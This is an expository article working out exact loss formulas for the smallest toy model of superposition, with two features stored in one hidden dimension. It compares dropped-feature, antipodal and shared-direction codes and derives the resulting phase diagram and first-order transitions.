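# Exact solutions of the smallest toy models of superposition

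## The model and the question it answers

A layer of a neural network exhibits superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph of a dog, and researchers usually assume that a network represents it as a direction in the layer's activation space. A space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, so when the features outnumber the dimensions, some directions must overlap, and a readout along one of them also picks up part of another feature. Researchers proposed superposition mainly to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and so make a network hard to interpret. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition in which the directions must overlap and a single decoder must still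 recover each feature to within a stated error.

The idea of superposition is older than its best-known demonstration, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the features inside Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the modern notion to early work on embeddings. *Toy Models of Superposition* added a network small enough to analyse, trained on features that the experimenters had made up and therefore knew.

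### The network, its data and its loss

Each input is a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and each number is one feature. One can think of the list as the activations of an imaginary larger network in which every neuron represents exactly one feature. The features are independent. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, so it is active with probability p = 1 − S. Its mean is p/2 and its mean square is p/3, so its variance is p/3 − p²/4. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution arbitrary and say that an exponential or a power law would also be natural.

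The network first compresses the input. It multiplies x by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, and the result is the hidden layer h = Wx. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that feature i gets in the hidden layer. The readout then tries to rebuild the input from h:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The weights are "tied", meaning that the same W is used for compression and readout. This makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature, but the network cannot write a feature in one direction and read it in another. The bias b has one number per feature. It can set the output for a feature that the network does not represent to that feature's average value. A negative bias can also push small amounts of noise below zero, where the ReLU removes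 them.

Training minimises the expected squared error, with a weight Iᵢ on each feature:

L = E[ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² ]

The weight is the feature's importance, since some features matter more to a task than others. For example, a classifier of dog breeds performs worse if it misses floppy ears than if it misses a detail of the background.

Written out for a single feature, the readout is

xᵢ′ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

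The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum after it is the source of interference, the error that one active feature causes in the reconstruction of another. Every other active feature adds a positive or negative amount to the sum, or nothing if its direction is perpendicular to feature i's. Amounts of opposite sign can cancel.

The smallest case worth studying has two features and one hidden dimension. There W is a pair of numbers [w₁, w₂], the hidden layer is the single number h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the outputs are

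x₁′ = ReLU(w₁²x₁ + w₁w₂x₂ + b₁)

x₂′ = ReLU(w₁w₂x₁ + w₂²x₂ + b₂)

Only the product w₁w₂ mixes the features. Reversing the sign of both weights changes nothing. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, so the problem depends only on S and I.

### Three inputs worked by hand

In the antipodal pair, W = [1, −1] and there is no bias. The two features share the one dimension but point in opposite directions along it, so h = x₁ − x₂. The squared errors in the table are calculated with importance 1 for both features.

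| Input | h | Before the ReLU | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.6) | (0.6, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (−0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.2, 0) | 0.32 |

When only one feature is active, the interference on the inactive feature is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the reconstruction is exact for any value of the active feature. *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, a tutorial notebook on this case, describes the ReLU as a switch, with the sign of h indicating which of the two features is active. This works only if the features are never negative, since otherwise the sign of h would be ambiguous.

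The scheme fails when both features are active. Their values partly cancel in h, and the output keeps only the difference, assigned to the larger feature. Both reconstructed values are therefore too low by the smaller of the two inputs. For example, the input (0.6, 0.4) produces the output (0.2, 0), an error of 0.4 in each feature. No decoder could correct every such case, because (0.6, 0.4), (0.2, 0) and (1, 0.8) all produce h = 0.2.

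### Why a linear readout gains nothing by overlapping features

Without the ReLU, the pairing fails even on inputs with only one active feature. The model reconstructs (0.6, 0) as (0.6, −0.6), and the squared error of 0.36 on the inactive feature equals the error from ignoring an active feature of size 0.6. Making the features rarer does not help much, because a single active feature is enough to cause this interference.

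A short calculation settles the matter for two features. Suppose the readout is linear and has the best possible bias, which makes the average error zero. What remains is variance, and with σ² = p/3 − p²/4 for the variance of one feature the loss is

L = σ² [ (1 − w₁²)² + I(1 − w₂²)² + (1 + I) w₁²w₂² ]

The first two terms, which Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit, shrink as the network represents each feature more fully. The last, which they call interference, is the loss added by overlap between features. They obtained the same form for any number of features, with Gaussian inputs in place of sparse ones, by adapting the exact theory of linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe and colleagues, 2013).

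The weights enter this formula only through their squares, so pointing the features in opposite directions is no better than pointing them the same way. In terms of a = w₁² and c = w₂², the bracket is a quadratic function whose matrix of second derivatives has determinant 4I − (1 + I)² = −(1 − I)². This is negative unless I = 1, so the surface is a saddle with no minimum where both weights are nonzero. The lowest point must lie on an edge, where one weight is zero. It is either W = [1, 0], with loss σ²I, or W = [0, 1], with loss σ². The network therefore keeps the more important feature and drops the other. If I = 1, the bracket simplifies to 1 + (1 − w₁² − w₂²)², and every W of length 1 gives the same minimum loss, σ².

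Sparsity appears only in the factor σ², which rescales the whole loss surface without changing which code is best. A linear network therefore has no sparsity level at which superposition becomes advantageous.

The two-feature result is a special case of a much older one. A linear autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds its input without any nonlinearity, can do no better than keep the top principal directions of the data, those along which the data vary most. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) gives this result and also derives that adding biases is equivalent to first subtracting the mean from the data. For the independent features of the toy model, this means that a linear network of width m keeps the m most important features and discards the rest, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) describes.

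Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, prove that the best weights for one hidden unit with tied weights and no bias lie along the leading eigenvector of E[xxᵀ], a matrix that still contains the means. For two equally important features that are never negative, this eigenvector has equal weights of the same sign, W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. The loss is then p/3 − p²/4, compared with p/3 for dropping one feature. This improvement comes from making up for the missing bias, not from representing a second feature. The difference, p²/4, is exactly the square of a feature's mean, and a bias would reduce the loss by the same amount by outputting p/2 for the dropped feature instead of zero.

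Untying the weights does not help a linear readout either. For features that are simply on or off, Shi and colleagues compare the ReLU readout of h = x₁ − x₂ with the best linear estimate from the same number. The linear estimate explains half the variance of each feature at every p. The ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are on, which has probability p². Dividing this probability by the variance of an on-or-off feature, p(1 − p), gives the unexplained fraction of the variance, p/(1 − p). At p = 0.1 the ReLU readout therefore explains about 89% of the variance, and this figure approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

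### Drop a feature or pair it?

With the ReLU in place, there is a choice between the antipodal pair and the dropped-feature code, W = [1, 0] or W = [0, 1], which gives the whole dimension to one feature and ignores the other. On the three inputs in the table, W = [1, 0] returns (0.6, 0), (0, 0) and (0.6, 0), with squared errors of 0, 0.36 and 0.16 at equal importance. Dropping does worse than pairing on the second input and better on the third, where it gets one of the two features right.

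Which code has the lower expected loss depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Without a bias, dropping the second feature adds I·x₂² to the loss whenever that feature is active, which has probability p. Pairing adds (1 + I) times the square of the smaller value, but only when both features are active, which has probability p². At S = 0.8, for example, 64% of inputs are entirely zero, 32% have one active feature and 4% have two. Elhage and colleagues make the same point for larger networks by splitting the loss according to how many features are active. As S approaches 1, the terms for zero and one active feature dominate, and negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is active.

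Pairing is most likely to be worthwhile when the second feature's importance, I, is neither very small nor very large. If I is very small, the network loses little by ignoring the second feature, and pairing would risk errors in the first feature for almost no benefit. If I is very large, the network does better to ignore the first feature instead.

The question is whether dropping a feature or pairing it with the other gives the lowest expected loss for a given sparsity S and relative importance I. Elhage and colleagues asked this for I from 0.1 to 10. They calculated which of the three codes [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1] has the lowest loss and compared the result with trained networks.

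### Why solve cases this small

Three codes are only three points in the plane of possible weights, and the best point could lie elsewhere. We can check this for a model with two features, one hidden dimension and no bias, because its loss depends on only two weights. Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, reported in a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition* that the expected loss in this case has an exact formula, which we can use to plot the whole loss surface and solve for its minima.

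Training a network gives less information than an exact solution. A run ends at some low point of the loss landscape, and nothing in the run shows whether a lower one exists. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Shi and colleagues therefore read the published phase diagrams, which map the code that appears at each sparsity and importance, as records of what training reached, which may not be the best the network could do. An exact solution gives that best result, so the two can be compared.

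The model's inventors wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They guessed that superposition itself would probably carry over, along with the mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They thought the learning dynamics and the geometry were "much more uncertain", and the small exact solutions describe the geometry.

Later work gives some support to that caution, on both the independence of the features and the size of the model. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) replaces the independent features with records of which words occur in pieces of internet text, and reports that interference between correlated features can help the reconstruction. Guo and colleagues use the same network with 10,000 features and distinguish two regimes. In the first, which includes the exact solutions, there are only a handful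 of features and dimensions, and the geometry of a few vectors determines the best arrangement. In the second, there are very many of both, and they treat the overlaps statistically, as random noise on each feature.

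## Comparing three ways to store two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues call their comparison of the codes [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1] a "toy model of the toy model". They keep the weights of each code fixed. With the bias also fixed at zero, each code's loss is a one-line formula in the activity p and the importance I. They credit Martin Wattenberg with introducing the method, and say that he and Jared Kaplan independently noticed that two features in one dimension was the simplest case to understand.

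### The loss of each code

Each feature is either zero or active, so there are four kinds of input. Because the features are independent, both are zero with probability (1 − p)², only the first is active with probability p(1 − p), only the second is active with the same probability, and both are active with probability p². An active feature is uniform between 0 and 1, so its mean square is ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/3.

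Take W = [1, 0] first. Its only cost is I·x₂², from the missing second feature. That averages I/3 whenever feature 2 is active, which has probability p:

L[1, 0] = I·p/3

The code W = [0, 1] is the mirror image. It loses feature 1, which has importance 1, so I does not appear:

L[0, 1] = p/3

In the antipodal pair, each output is too low by min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of the two inputs, as in the worked example earlier. This error is zero unless both features are active.

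It remains to find the mean square of the smaller of two uniform numbers. Both numbers exceed t with probability (1 − t)², so the smaller one has density 2(1 − t), and

E[min²] = ∫ t²·2(1 − t) dt = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6

The first feature's error has weight 1 and the second's has weight I, so an input with both features active costs (1 + I)/6 on average. Such inputs have probability p²:

L[1, −1] = (1 + I)·p²/6

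The table shows the average cost of each kind of input under each code.

| Input | Probability | [1, 0] | [0, 1] | [1, −1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both zero | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 1 active | p(1 − p) | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Only feature 2 active | p(1 − p) | I/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both active | p² | I/3 | 1/3 | (1 + I)/6 |
| Expected loss | | I·p/3 | p/3 | (1 + I)·p²/6 |

An independent formula in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS* (Gerraty, 2023) gives the same values. It covers the zero-bias loss for any choice of the two weights at I = 1. Substituting [1, 0] gives p/3, and substituting [−1, 1], the same code as [1, −1], gives p²/3.

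### Why sparsity favours the pair

The loss from dropping a feature is proportional to p, and the loss from pairing is proportional to p². Halving p therefore halves the first loss and quarters the second. For any fixed I above zero, pairing has the lower loss once the features are rare enough.

With p = 0.1, 81% of inputs are empty, 18% have one active feature and 1% have two. With I = 0.5, dropping feature 2 gives an average loss of 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167 on the 10% of inputs where that feature is active, for an expected loss of 0.0167. Dropping feature 1 would double the expected loss to 0.0333. Pairing gives an average loss of 1.5/6 = 0.25 on the 1% of inputs where both features are active, for an expected loss of 0.0025. A collision causes 1.5 times as much loss as omitting feature 2 but happens a tenth as often, so the expected loss from pairing is smaller by a factor of 6.7.

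At p = 0.8 and the same importance, the order reverses. Both features are active on 64% of inputs, so pairing has an expected loss of 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, compared with 0.8 × 0.167 ≈ 0.133 for dropping feature 2.

The contrast between p and p² does not depend on the uniform distribution. Shi and colleagues make the same comparison for two equally important features that are either 0 or 1, as does *Random Superposition* (Edmonds, 2024). Dropping one feature then gives an expected loss of p and pairing them gives 2p², so pairing has the lower loss only when p is below 1/2. Collisions do more damage here because both features have the value 1 and both are lost entirely. With uniform values, each feature's error in a collision is only the smaller of the two values, and the mean square of the smaller value is half that of a single active value.

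Something similar holds in much larger models. Guo and colleagues find that when most features go unrepresented, the loss per feature is approximately the activity p times the mean square of an active value, or p/3 for uniform features. When the layer is wide enough to represent every feature, the loss grows with the square of the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor.

### Where the boundary lies

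Pairing beats dropping feature 2 when (1 + I)p²/6 is less than I·p/3. Dividing both sides by p and rearranging gives

p < 2I/(1 + I)

The same steps for dropping feature 1 give

p < 2/(1 + I)

The pair is the best of the three codes only if it has a lower loss than the better dropped-feature code. For I ≤ 1, that code is [1, 0], so the first condition determines whether the pair is best. For I ≥ 1, it is [0, 1], so the second condition applies.

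| Importance I | Cheaper feature to drop | Pairing wins when | In terms of sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Feature 2 | p < 0.182 | S > 0.818 |
| 0.5 | Feature 2 | p < 0.667 | S > 0.333 |
| 1 | Either | p < 1 | S > 0 |
| 2 | Feature 1 | p < 0.667 | S > 0.333 |
| 10 | Feature 1 | p < 0.182 | S > 0.818 |

The thresholds are the same for I = 0.1 and I = 10, and for I = 0.5 and I = 2, because only the ratio of the two importances matters. Swapping the names of the features turns I into 1/I and rescales the loss, which doesn't change the ranking.

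The threshold also gives the size of pairing's advantage. The loss from dropping the less important feature, divided by the loss from pairing, equals the threshold divided by p. At I = 0.5 and p = 0.1, this ratio is 0.667/0.1, the factor of 6.7 found above. At I = 0.1 and the same p, it is only 1.8.

In the row for equal importance, pairing has the lower loss at any sparsity. At I = 1, a collision adds 2/6 = 1/3 to the loss on average, the same as an omission. The two codes therefore differ only in how often these errors happen, and two features cannot be active together more often than one of them is active. The codes tie only at p = 1, where both features are active in every input.

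When I is below 1, a collision causes more loss than omitting feature 2, since (1 + I)/6 is greater than I/3. Pairing represents the less important feature, but collisions cause errors in the more important one. Pairing therefore has a lower average loss than omitting feature 2 only if collisions are rare enough.

### The phase diagram

Plotting the winning code at every combination of I and p gives the theoretical phase diagram. Elhage and colleagues colour theirs by whether feature 2, which they call the "extra" feature, is absent, shares the dimension with feature 1, or has the dimension to itself. Importance runs from 0.1 to 10. They give the range of the other axis as 1.0 to 0.01. If those values are p, the features range from always active to active on one input in a hundred.

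The zero-bias formulas divide this map into three regions. On logarithmic axes, with p increasing upwards, the pair occupies a tent-shaped region that peaks at I = 1 and p = 1. The solution that drops feature 2 occupies the region to the left, and the solution that drops feature 1 occupies the region to the right. Far from the peak, the sides of the tent are nearly straight, with p close to 2I on the left and 2/I on the right.

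Reading the map across at a fixed p shows how the range of importances that favours pairing widens as the features become rarer. Solving the two conditions for I instead of p gives

p/(2 − p) < I < (2 − p)/p

At p = 0.9 the range is narrow, from 0.82 to 1.22. At p = 0.5 it runs from 1/3 to 3, and at p = 0.1 from 0.053 to 19. When p is below 0.18, the range extends past both ends of the plotted axis, so the pair is the best solution everywhere in that part of the map.

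With p fixed at 0.5, the best code changes twice as I increases from 0.1 to 10. Below I = 1/3, it stores only feature 1. Between 1/3 and 3, it stores both features as an antipodal pair, and above 3 it stores only feature 2. For every p below 1, there is a range of I where the antipodal pair is best. The two regions where one feature is dropped therefore meet only at the peak of the tent, where all three codes have a loss of 1/3.

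Along the top edge, where both features are always active, the pair is never the single best option and ties for best only at the peak. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' conclusion that superposition requires sparsity.

### Why the crossing is a first-order transition

With I = 0.5 again, the lowest of the three losses is the pair's, p²/4, until p reaches 2/3, and from there it is the loss from dropping feature 2, p/6. Both losses equal 1/9 at p = 2/3, so the lowest loss does not jump there, but its slope falls from p/2 = 1/3 to 1/6.

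The slope halves at every boundary point except the peak, whatever the importance, because at any point a curve proportional to p² is twice as steep as the straight line from the origin to that point. The best weights also change abruptly. When I is below 1, the second weight jumps from −1 to 0 as p crosses the boundary.

The name for this comes from the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, who classified phase transitions by the lowest derivative of the free energy that jumps. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) applies the scheme to neural networks, replacing the free energy with the minimised loss. If L(a) is the lowest loss attainable at a setting a, a transition is nth-order when the nth derivative of L is the first to be discontinuous. Here a is p or I, and the first derivative jumps, so the transition is first-order. In boiling, the standard physical example, liquid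 and vapour have equal free energy at the boiling point but very different densities. In the toy model, the loss corresponds to the free energy and the weights to the density.

The corners are easier to see when I varies and p is fixed, because each code's loss is then a straight line in I. At p = 0.5, the lowest loss rises with slope 1/6 until I = 1/3, then with slope 1/24 until I = 3, and is constant after that. Elhage and colleagues likewise explain that the derivative of the optimal loss is discontinuous because the loss functions cross.

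*Toy Models of Superposition* uses "phase change" loosely, with a footnote defining it as any "discontinuous change" rather than the technical sense of a discontinuity that arises only as a system becomes infinitely large. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a study of how attention layers learn to copy, uses the technical sense. In a finite system with random fluctuations, measurable quantities normally change smoothly because the system spends some of its time in each of the competing states. The change becomes sharp only in the infinite limit, where even a tiny advantage for one state is enough to keep the system in that state.

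Even a model with two weights can have a sharp corner in its minimised loss, because the calculation has no fluctuations. The calculation always uses the code with the lowest loss, however small the margin. Ziyin and Ueda obtain the minimised loss by taking the temperature to zero, which also removes the fluctuations. They prove that the minimised loss of a network of finite depth cannot jump, and they attribute the jumps sometimes measured during training to gradient-based training getting stuck in local minima.

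Part of the sharpness comes from the method, though. It compares only three fixed codes, so the best code can only change by a jump. If the weights were free to vary, the best code might instead move gradually from one arrangement to another. *Phase Transitions in Attention* says a first-order transition needs two separate minima that are both still locally stable when their values become equal. Comparing the losses of fixed codes cannot show whether this condition is met. In the comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, McGrath reports one continuous change and one apparently discontinuous change on the exact loss surface.

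### None of the three codes is a minimum

The calculation ranks three guessed codes but does not show that any of them is a local optimum. When the bias is zero, none of them is, because a small change to the weights improves each one.

Lengthening both of the pair's weights slightly, so that their squares become 1 + δ, reduces the total error when δ is small enough. An input with one active feature x then gives the output (1 + δ)x, which adds an error of only δ²x². When both features are active, the output for the larger one was too low, and the longer weights raise it. If M is the larger value and m the smaller, the squared error in the larger feature falls by about 2δ·m(M − m), which averages δ/6. Over all inputs the average reduction is (1 + I)p²δ/12, which for small δ is larger than the added error because the added error is proportional to δ².

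A small change also improves the dropped-feature codes. Changing [1, 0] to [1, ε], where ε is small and positive, makes the output for feature 2 about εx₁ instead of zero when both features are active, which is a little closer to the true value on average. This reduces the expected loss by I·ε·p²/2, before counting the errors that the change introduces, which are again of second order. The same holds for [0, 1] with the features exchanged. For features of equal importance, Gerraty lists all the points where the loss surface is flat, and none of the three codes is among them.

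Outputting zero for a dropped feature puts dropping at a disadvantage, as Shi and colleagues point out about their own comparison. Using a bias to output the feature's mean instead lowers the loss from dropping it and moves the thresholds.

The list also leaves out a good code, the shared-direction code W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. At equal importance, with a linear readout and no bias, its loss is p/3 − p²/4. Adding the ReLU changes nothing, because neither output is ever negative. At every p, this loss is lower than the p/3 from dropping a feature. It is also lower than the pair's p²/3 when p is above 4/7, or S below about 0.43. When both features are always active, its loss is 1/12, a quarter of the 1/3 for all three listed codes.

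## The exact loss for every choice of the two weights

Comparing a short list of codes can miss a better one, as it missed the shared-direction code. A formula for the expected loss at every pair of weights [w₁, w₂] removes that risk. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath described how to derive one and plotted some of the loss surfaces, but left out the formula itself. McGrath called the derivation "mathematically simple but somewhat long-winded". Benjamin Gerraty, a PhD student at the University of Melbourne, supplied the formula in June 2023. Gerraty (2023) first mentioned in *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability* that the two-feature model without a bias has an exact solution, and five days later carried out the integral for two equally important features in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*.

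### Two tricks for the integral

The expected loss is an average over all inputs. It is awkward to calculate because each feature has a positive probability of being exactly zero and otherwise varies continuously between 0 and 1. The ReLU also follows one formula where its argument is positive and another where it is negative.

McGrath's first trick is to represent the zeros by delta functions. A delta function δ(x) stands for one unit of probability concentrated at x = 0, and integrating against it simply means setting x to zero. The density of one feature is then S·δ(x) plus p times the uniform density. Multiplying the densities of two independent features gives four terms, so with g(x₁, x₂) for the squared error on a given input,

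L = S²·g(0, 0) + Sp ∫ g(x₁, 0) dx₁ + Sp ∫ g(0, x₂) dx₂ + p² ∬ g(x₁, x₂) dx₁dx₂

where every integral runs from 0 to 1. These are the four kinds of input used for the fixed codes. Without a bias, an empty input produces an empty output, so the first term is zero.

The second trick removes the ReLU. ReLU(f) is zero where f is negative, so integrating ReLU(f) over a region is the same as integrating f over the part of the region where f is positive. Likewise, integrating ReLU(f)² over the region is the same as integrating f² over that part.

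The two outputs are ReLU(w₁h) and ReLU(w₂h), where h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so both can change formula only on the line h = 0, which passes through the origin. If the weights have the same sign, this line does not cross the inside of the square of possible inputs, so h never changes sign there. If they have opposite signs, the line cuts the square in two, and exactly one output is nonzero on each side. In every case, computing the loss reduces to integrating polynomials over regions with straight edges.

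### Weights of the same sign

When both weights are positive or both are negative, the ReLU never does anything. The loss then depends on the data only through the mean square p/3 and the average product of the two features, which is p²/4. For equal importance, with r² = w₁² + w₂²,

L = (p/3)[1 + (1 − r²)²] − (p²/2)·w₁w₂(2 − r²)

The first term depends only on the overall length r, and the second rewards a large product w₁w₂ as long as r² is below 2. (Above 2 there is nothing to gain, because the first term alone is already more than 2p/3.) For a given length, the product is largest when the weights are equal, and then w₁w₂ = r²/2. Substituting this gives

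L = p/3 − p²/4 + (p/3 + p²/4)(1 − r²)²

The minimum is at r = 1, which is the shared-direction code w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2, with loss p/3 − p²/4.

This code outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2 for both features. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime and found it where sparsity is low and both features are important. Elhage and colleagues, who had seen correlated features collapse onto one direction, replied that they had not realised this could happen without correlation.

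No decoder can do better than this readout, because the hidden layer contains only the sum x₁ + x₂. Since the two features have the same distribution, the best estimate of each is half the sum, which the readout already returns. The total loss equals the variance of a single feature, so the code explains exactly half the variance of each feature at any sparsity. Under Shi and colleagues' stricter definition, this is superposition only if the tolerance is as loose as one half.

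Gerraty also calculates the second derivatives at this point. They are p² for turning the weights towards [1, 0] or [0, 1], and (2/3)p(4 + 3p) for changing their length. Both are positive whenever p > 0, so the shared-direction code is then a local minimum. At p = 0.1 the values are 0.01 and 0.287, so near the minimum the loss rises much more slowly when the weights turn than when their length changes.

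### Weights of opposite signs

In this region, when only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference, as it did for the antipodal pair, and the remaining error comes from weights whose length is not exactly 1. When both features are active, the line h = 0 separates the inputs for which one feature produces an output from those for which the other does.

For equal importance, Gerraty reports that the surface is flat only where w₁ = −w₂, so we can give both weights the same length and write q for its square. Let M be the larger of the two active values and m the smaller. The output for the larger feature is q(M − m) and the output for the smaller is zero, so the squared error is

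(M − q(M − m))² + m²

For two uniform numbers, the mean squares of M and m add up to 2/3, the mean of M(M − m) is 1/4, and the mean of (M − m)² is 1/6. The average error in a collision is therefore 2/3 − q/2 + q²/6. Adding the inputs with one active feature gives

L = (2p(1 − p)/3)(1 − q)² + p²(2/3 − q/2 + q²/6)

At q = 1 this is p²/3, the loss of the fixed pair. But the expression is quadratic in q, and its minimum is at

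q = w² = (8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p) = (3 + 5S)/(2(1 + 3S))

with loss

L = p²(32 − 25p)/(24(4 − 3p))

The best q can also be written 1 + p/(8 − 6p), which is always above 1. The trade-off is the same as for the fixed pair, where longer weights reduce the error in collisions, so the best weights get longer as collisions become more frequent. Their length reaches √1.5 ≈ 1.22 when both features are always active.

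This adjustment lowers the loss very little when the data is sparse. Compared with W = [1, −1], the loss falls by a fraction p/(8(4 − 3p)), which is 0.3% at p = 0.1 and 12.5% at p = 1. So for equally important features, the fixed antipodal code approximates the true minimum well over most of the range of p.

### The crossing at S ≈ 0.418

The two minima have the same loss when

p/3 − p²/4 = p²(32 − 25p)/(24(4 − 3p))

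Multiplying out and dividing by p leaves 43p² − 80p + 32 = 0. In terms of sparsity this is

43S² − 6S − 5 = 0

whose only solution between 0 and 1 is S* = (3 + 4√14)/43 ≈ 0.418. Gerraty's slides give the same value. They also list a crossing at S = 0, which should be S = 1, where no feature is ever active and every code has zero loss. At S = 0 the losses are far apart, as the table shows.

| Sparsity S | Activity p | Loss, shared direction | Loss, opposite directions | Length of each opposite weight |
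|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.2917 | 1.225 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1108 | 0.1558 | 1.088 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1100 | 0.1159 | 1.066 |
| 0.418 | 0.582 | 0.1093 | 0.1093 | 1.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1042 | 0.0813 | 1.049 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 1.007 |

Storing the features in opposite directions is better above S*, and storing them in the same direction is better below it. For the fixed pair the crossing was at S ≈ 0.43, so optimising the length of the weights moves it only slightly.

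The shared-direction code always explains half the variance of each feature. The pair explains about 95% at p = 0.1, and less as collisions become more common. The crossing is at S*, where the pair also explains only half.

The exact surface also shows that both competing codes are locally stable when they tie, which the fixed codes did not show. Gerraty's second derivatives are positive for both the pair and the shared-direction code at every sparsity below 1. Both minima therefore exist on both sides of S*, as a first-order transition requires. As the features become denser, the best weights jump at S* from about [1.06, −1.06] to [0.71, 0.71], and the slope of the lowest loss with respect to p drops from 0.36 to 0.04.

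McGrath had seen the same two minima in the plots, counting [w₁, w₂] and [−w₁, −w₂] as one code, and described the change between them as apparently discontinuous. McGrath also noticed that near a transition the lowest minimum can have a much smaller basin of attraction than the other, meaning fewer starting weights lead downhill to it.

### The dropped-feature code is a pass, not a valley

Neither minimum resembles W = [1, 0]. To see what happens there, hold w₁ at 1 and move w₂ slightly away from zero.

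On the positive side, the loss falls with a slope of −Ip²/2 because the output for feature 2 in a collision is no longer zero, as with the earlier change to [1, ε].

If w₂ is slightly negative instead, the output for feature 2 stays at zero for almost every input in which feature 1 is active. The improvement is gone, and the loss changes only in proportion to w₂², so its slope at w₂ = 0 is zero on this side.

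The surface therefore has a kink along w₂ = 0, and [1, 0] can't be a minimum at any sparsity or importance. With p = 0.5 and equal importance, for example, dropping feature 2 gives a loss of 0.1667. Changing w₂ to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.1543, while changing it to −0.1 lowers it only to 0.1657. The kink comes from the corner in the ReLU, and similar seams appear in larger models. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023), the exact loss is not analytic at arrangements of four features in a square, meaning that no single power series describes it there.

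At equal importance, any continuous path from the shared-direction code to the antipodal pair must pass through a point where one weight is zero. If the other weight is w, the loss at that point is (p/3)[1 + (1 − w²)²], which has its minimum, p/3, at w = ±1. The lowest crossing points are therefore the dropped-feature codes, [1, 0] and [0, 1], and their sign-reversed copies.

The loss rises by p²/4 from the shared-direction code to this crossing. At S* the rise is 0.085, more than half the loss at the minimum. At p = 0.1 it is only 0.0025, so in sparse data the shared-direction code is still a minimum, but a very shallow one.

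### Unequal importance

Gerraty's slides extend the calculation to a second feature with importance I, by putting I in front of that feature's error in each integral, and show contour plots of the result. Completing the integrals gives a formula for each combination of signs. When the signs are the same,

L = (p/3)[(1 − w₁²)² + I(1 − w₂²)² + (1 + I)w₁²w₂²] − (p²/2)·w₁w₂[(1 − w₁²) + I(1 − w₂²)]

The first bracket is the same as in the linear model with a bias. The remaining terms appear because this model has no bias, so the features' positive means still contribute to the loss.

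When the signs are opposite, write a and c for the lengths of w₁ and w₂. If a is at least as large as c,

L = (p/3)(1 − a²)² + (Ip/3)[(1 − p)(1 − c²)² + p] + p²[ac(1 − a²)/2 + a²c²/3 − (1 + a²)c³/(12a) − Ic³(3 − c²)/(12a)]

Setting a = c = 1 gives (1 + I)p²/6, the loss of the fixed pair. As before, it is enough to study I ≤ 1.

The minima of these formulas are not as simple as those at I = 1, but they are easy to find numerically. For dense data, at p = 0.8, the best code has weights of the same sign for every importance in the table.

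| Importance I | Best weights at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.97, 0.11] |
| 0.5 | [0.78, 0.60] |
| 1 | [0.71, 0.71] |
| 2 | [0.60, 0.78] |
| 10 | [0.11, 0.97] |

Comparing only the fixed codes gives sudden switches over this range, from dropping feature 2 to pairing the features and then to dropping feature 1. On the exact loss surface, the best code instead rotates continuously as the importances change. The shared-direction code and the nearly dropped codes are the same minimum at different importances.

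### A continuous shift that ends in a jump

Two of the surfaces in McGrath's comment have minima that resemble codes from the fixed list, and the minimum moves smoothly from one to the other as sparsity changes. McGrath uses this to explain why the trained networks' phase diagram is blurred around the triple point, where the regions for dropping the first feature, dropping the second, and pairing them meet. The rotation at p = 0.8 is a continuous change of this kind and happens in the same part of the diagram. It only partly explains the blurring, though, because the trained networks had biases and these formulas do not.

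Changing the sparsity also moves the opposite-sign minimum smoothly. The effect is clearest when one feature matters much less than the other. With I = 0.1, the best weights are as follows.

| Activity p | Best weights at I = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | [1.01, −0.97] |
| 0.10 | [1.01, −0.93] |
| 0.15 | [1.02, −0.85] |
| 0.20 | [1.03, −0.69] |
| Just below 0.210 | [1.03, −0.61] |
| Just above 0.210 | [1.00, 0.02] |

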